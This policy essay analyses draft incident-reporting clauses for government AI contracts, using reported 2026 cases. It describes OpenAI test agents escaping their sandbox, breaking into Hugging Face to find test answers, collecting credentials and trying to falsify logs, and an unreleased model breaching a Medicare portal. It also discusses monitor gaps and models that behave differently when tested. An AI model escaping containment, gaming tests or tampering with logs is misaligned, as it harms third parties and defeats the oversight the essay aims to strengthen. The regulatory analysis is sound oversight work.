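In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but some gained it on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. They contacted Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

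The illustrative clause would not have covered most of this. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no government had received it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but a government that had licensed it could have invoked the clause only for what that model did.

Paragraph 1 should therefore cover every model the developer runs. The limits should be narrower, because taking tools away from a tax office would not contain a prototype in a laboratory. They should apply to the supplied model only if the evaluator finds the same fault in it. The prototype would need a different limit, such as stopping the tests. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, but no agreement with a government required it to.

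A notice due after 72 hours also comes too late for an attack that lasts three days. Earlier warnings would have been more useful, and OpenAI had several. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to the same kind of test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents got out the next day through a different flaw. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

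Neither of those alerts concerned an outside system, so paragraph 1 would not have applied even with the wider scope. A second trigger could cover near misses, in which a model gets around controls meant to contain it. OpenAI would then have had to report the 27 June alert by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face. A near miss should lead only to a report, because a developer that lost business over each near miss would have a reason to define the term narrowly.

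### The Medicare files

The other break-in happened during research into medical spending. An unreleased OpenAI model failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates this to 18 June, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. Because an event's date can depend on the time zone, a clause that counts in hours should specify one.

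OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

If the deadlines had run from 12 August and the clause had covered unreleased models, the notice would have been due on 15 August and the evaluator's check on 11 September, the day Services Australia first noticed the email.

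The government was also slow to respond. Its staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline, and the prime minister's office heard only on 19 September. Paragraph 3 therefore requires a named contact, who should be reachable at night and have to acknowledge the notice. The government also needs its own list of whom to tell next.

### When should the clock start?

The answer decides whether OpenAI would have been on time.

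| The clock starts | Hugging Face notice due | Medicare notice due |
|---|---|---|
| At the event | 14 July; OpenAI was 6 days late | 21 June; OpenAI was 81 days late |
| At discovery | 23 July; OpenAI was on time | 15 August at the latest; OpenAI was at least 26 days late |
| When discovery was reasonably possible | Disputed, perhaps as early as 29 May | Disputed, perhaps as early as 21 June |

A deadline that runs from the event gives developers a strong reason to watch their models, but it can be impossible to meet. OpenAI would have missed every deadline for the Medicare breach before learning of it. A developer in that position may see little point in reporting at all.

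Starting at discovery is fairer in that respect, but it favours a developer that doesn't look. The government also has to rely on the developer's account of when it found out.

If the deadline runs from when the company could reasonably have discovered the problem, the company gains no advantage by not looking, but the parties may argue about what was reasonable. On 26 May, agents used exposed passwords belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting unauthorized internet access. Someone could argue that OpenAI should have found the misuse of the passwords that day. OpenAI could answer that it has no evidence linking this activity to the July attack, and that one team's observation does not mean the company knew.

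Paragraph 2 is meant to narrow that argument by listing the monitoring in advance. If the agreement requires an alarm whenever a model under test reaches the internet without permission, the evaluator only has to decide whether the alarm should have gone off. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI now has such an alarm, and that it allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

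The clause should also require a developer that discovers one incident to search for others. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review old test and training runs, and it found the Medicare breach during that review. Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. A complete search within 30 days may be impossible, so the clause could set one deadline for reviewing the riskiest runs and a later one for the rest.

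### Monitoring a model in use

A government can learn about a model's behaviour from logs, incident reports, outside evaluators and tests before release, but each of these leaves gaps that matter for the clause.

Logs record what the model did, and sometimes the reasoning it wrote down beforehand. OpenAI is extending automated monitors that read both, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that claim after studying the incident, and it does not say how many false alarms the system would have raised. Since the agents in that attack tried to falsify logs, developers should also keep copies of the logs where a model can't alter them.

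Incident reporting depends on the developer's willingness to report. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

Outside evaluators are more independent, but they can examine only what they receive. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which raise the hardest questions about OpenAI's own decisions, fell outside those dates. The clause should let the evaluator choose which period to examine.

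Tests before release can show what a model can do. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, early access to new models. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* says the companies would supply versions with reduced or disabled safeguards so that CAISI can look for national security risks. Such a test shows what might happen if the safeguards failed, but less about ordinary use. OpenAI found that the instructions and software its customers get could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during one test more than a hundredfold. The parties to the clause would want results for both the version with weakened safeguards and the version customers use. Neither test would have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

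The test for restoring service also cannot rule out a low break-in rate. If the true rate were one in 1,000, an evaluator who ran the repaired model 3,000 times would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no break-ins. At that rate, agencies running 10,000 tasks a day would face about ten break-ins daily.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real work. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. People scored 0.92. A model that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests. The evaluator can replay real tasks and compare the results with logs from normal use, but can't rule this out.

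The clause would be even harder to apply to classified work. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it could not have reported a break-in during that work, and the deadline might never start. The government would have to report on itself, although it might want to keep using the model and might have ordered the access. An evaluator with a security clearance could read the logs inside the government's network and tell the developer only that a trigger had occurred. The government would also have to impose any limits, because a developer may have no way to switch off a copy running on military systems. Intelligence agencies will probably insist on excluding operations in which they told the model to break in. The evaluator should then at least be able to check that somebody gave the order.

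### Should the steps be automatic?

On 27 June OpenAI's staff had an alert and the right explanation for it, but they let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if it triggers one of the most severe alerts and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

Whether a step should be automatic depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack does 500 units of harm and a pause prevents it. Cutting off tools unnecessarily costs 10. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, a pause is worthwhile when

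500p > 10(1 − p),

which is true if p is above about 2 percent. If stopping all use costs 200, p has to be above about 29 percent. A weak signal can therefore justify an automatic cut in tool access, but stopping all use needs better evidence and probably a person to judge it.

This is why paragraph 4 makes only the first limit automatic. A clinic may lose its appointment system when the tools stop, so the agreement should list the services that need a backup before anyone switches the model on.

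Letting officials decide whether to impose the heavier limits carries the opposite risk: a government that depends on the model, as the Pentagon depended on Claude, may never impose them. The agreement could instead have the limits take effect unless a named official signs a decision to keep using the model and gives reasons. That official might sign every time, but there would be a record of who signed.

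The emergency route also depends on judgement, and a government could abuse it to pressure a developer in another dispute. The seven-day limit reduces what the government could gain by doing so. A week without tools could still be expensive, so the developer should be able to claim compensation if the evaluator finds that there was no emergency.

### Do penalties discourage reporting?

A developer that reports a break-in starts a calendar that could end with the loss of a government's business. If it stays silent, perhaps nobody will find out. Suppose reporting costs the developer R, hiding the incident costs it K if someone else discovers it, and the chance of discovery is d. Reporting is then cheaper only if

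R < dK.

If reporting costs $5 million and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, being caught has to cost more than $50 million for reporting to be the cheaper choice. New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of not reporting, although lost customers could add far more.

Raising K is the obvious response, but it works only up to a point. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that AI companies are almost too rich to fine and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports his view and the recommendations of the Australian government's review of the Medicare breach. One recommendation is that officials consider an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Such an offence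 could make companies more careful to prevent incidents, but it could also make it more dangerous for people to write an honest report after one.

The review also recommends considering mandatory reports with time limits, and exploring protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. It compares this protection with Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that companies share about cyberattacks. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. But its plan for a new AI law does not address limited use, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The penalties are also still undecided.

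American aviation offers a precedent. Since the 1970s, pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days have generally been able to avoid a penalty, provided that the violation involved no crime or accident. The comparison isn't exact, because a model's mistake may have no witnesses, whereas a pilot's often does.

The Medicare case partly supports both sides. OpenAI reported a breach that the government might never have found, when notification was at the company's discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But it reported the breach 29 days after recording it, so the absence of a penalty did not produce a prompt report. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations".

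The illustrative clause keeps R low by attaching no limits to an incident that the developer reports on time and repairs, except under the emergency route, which ends when the danger does. The clause could raise K by removing the three extra days and moving straight to the ban on new users if the developer knew about an incident for more than 72 hours and the government heard of it from someone else. Letting the evaluator inspect logs without warning and protecting employees who report incidents would raise d, which is especially useful because it makes silence riskier without making an honest report more burdensome.
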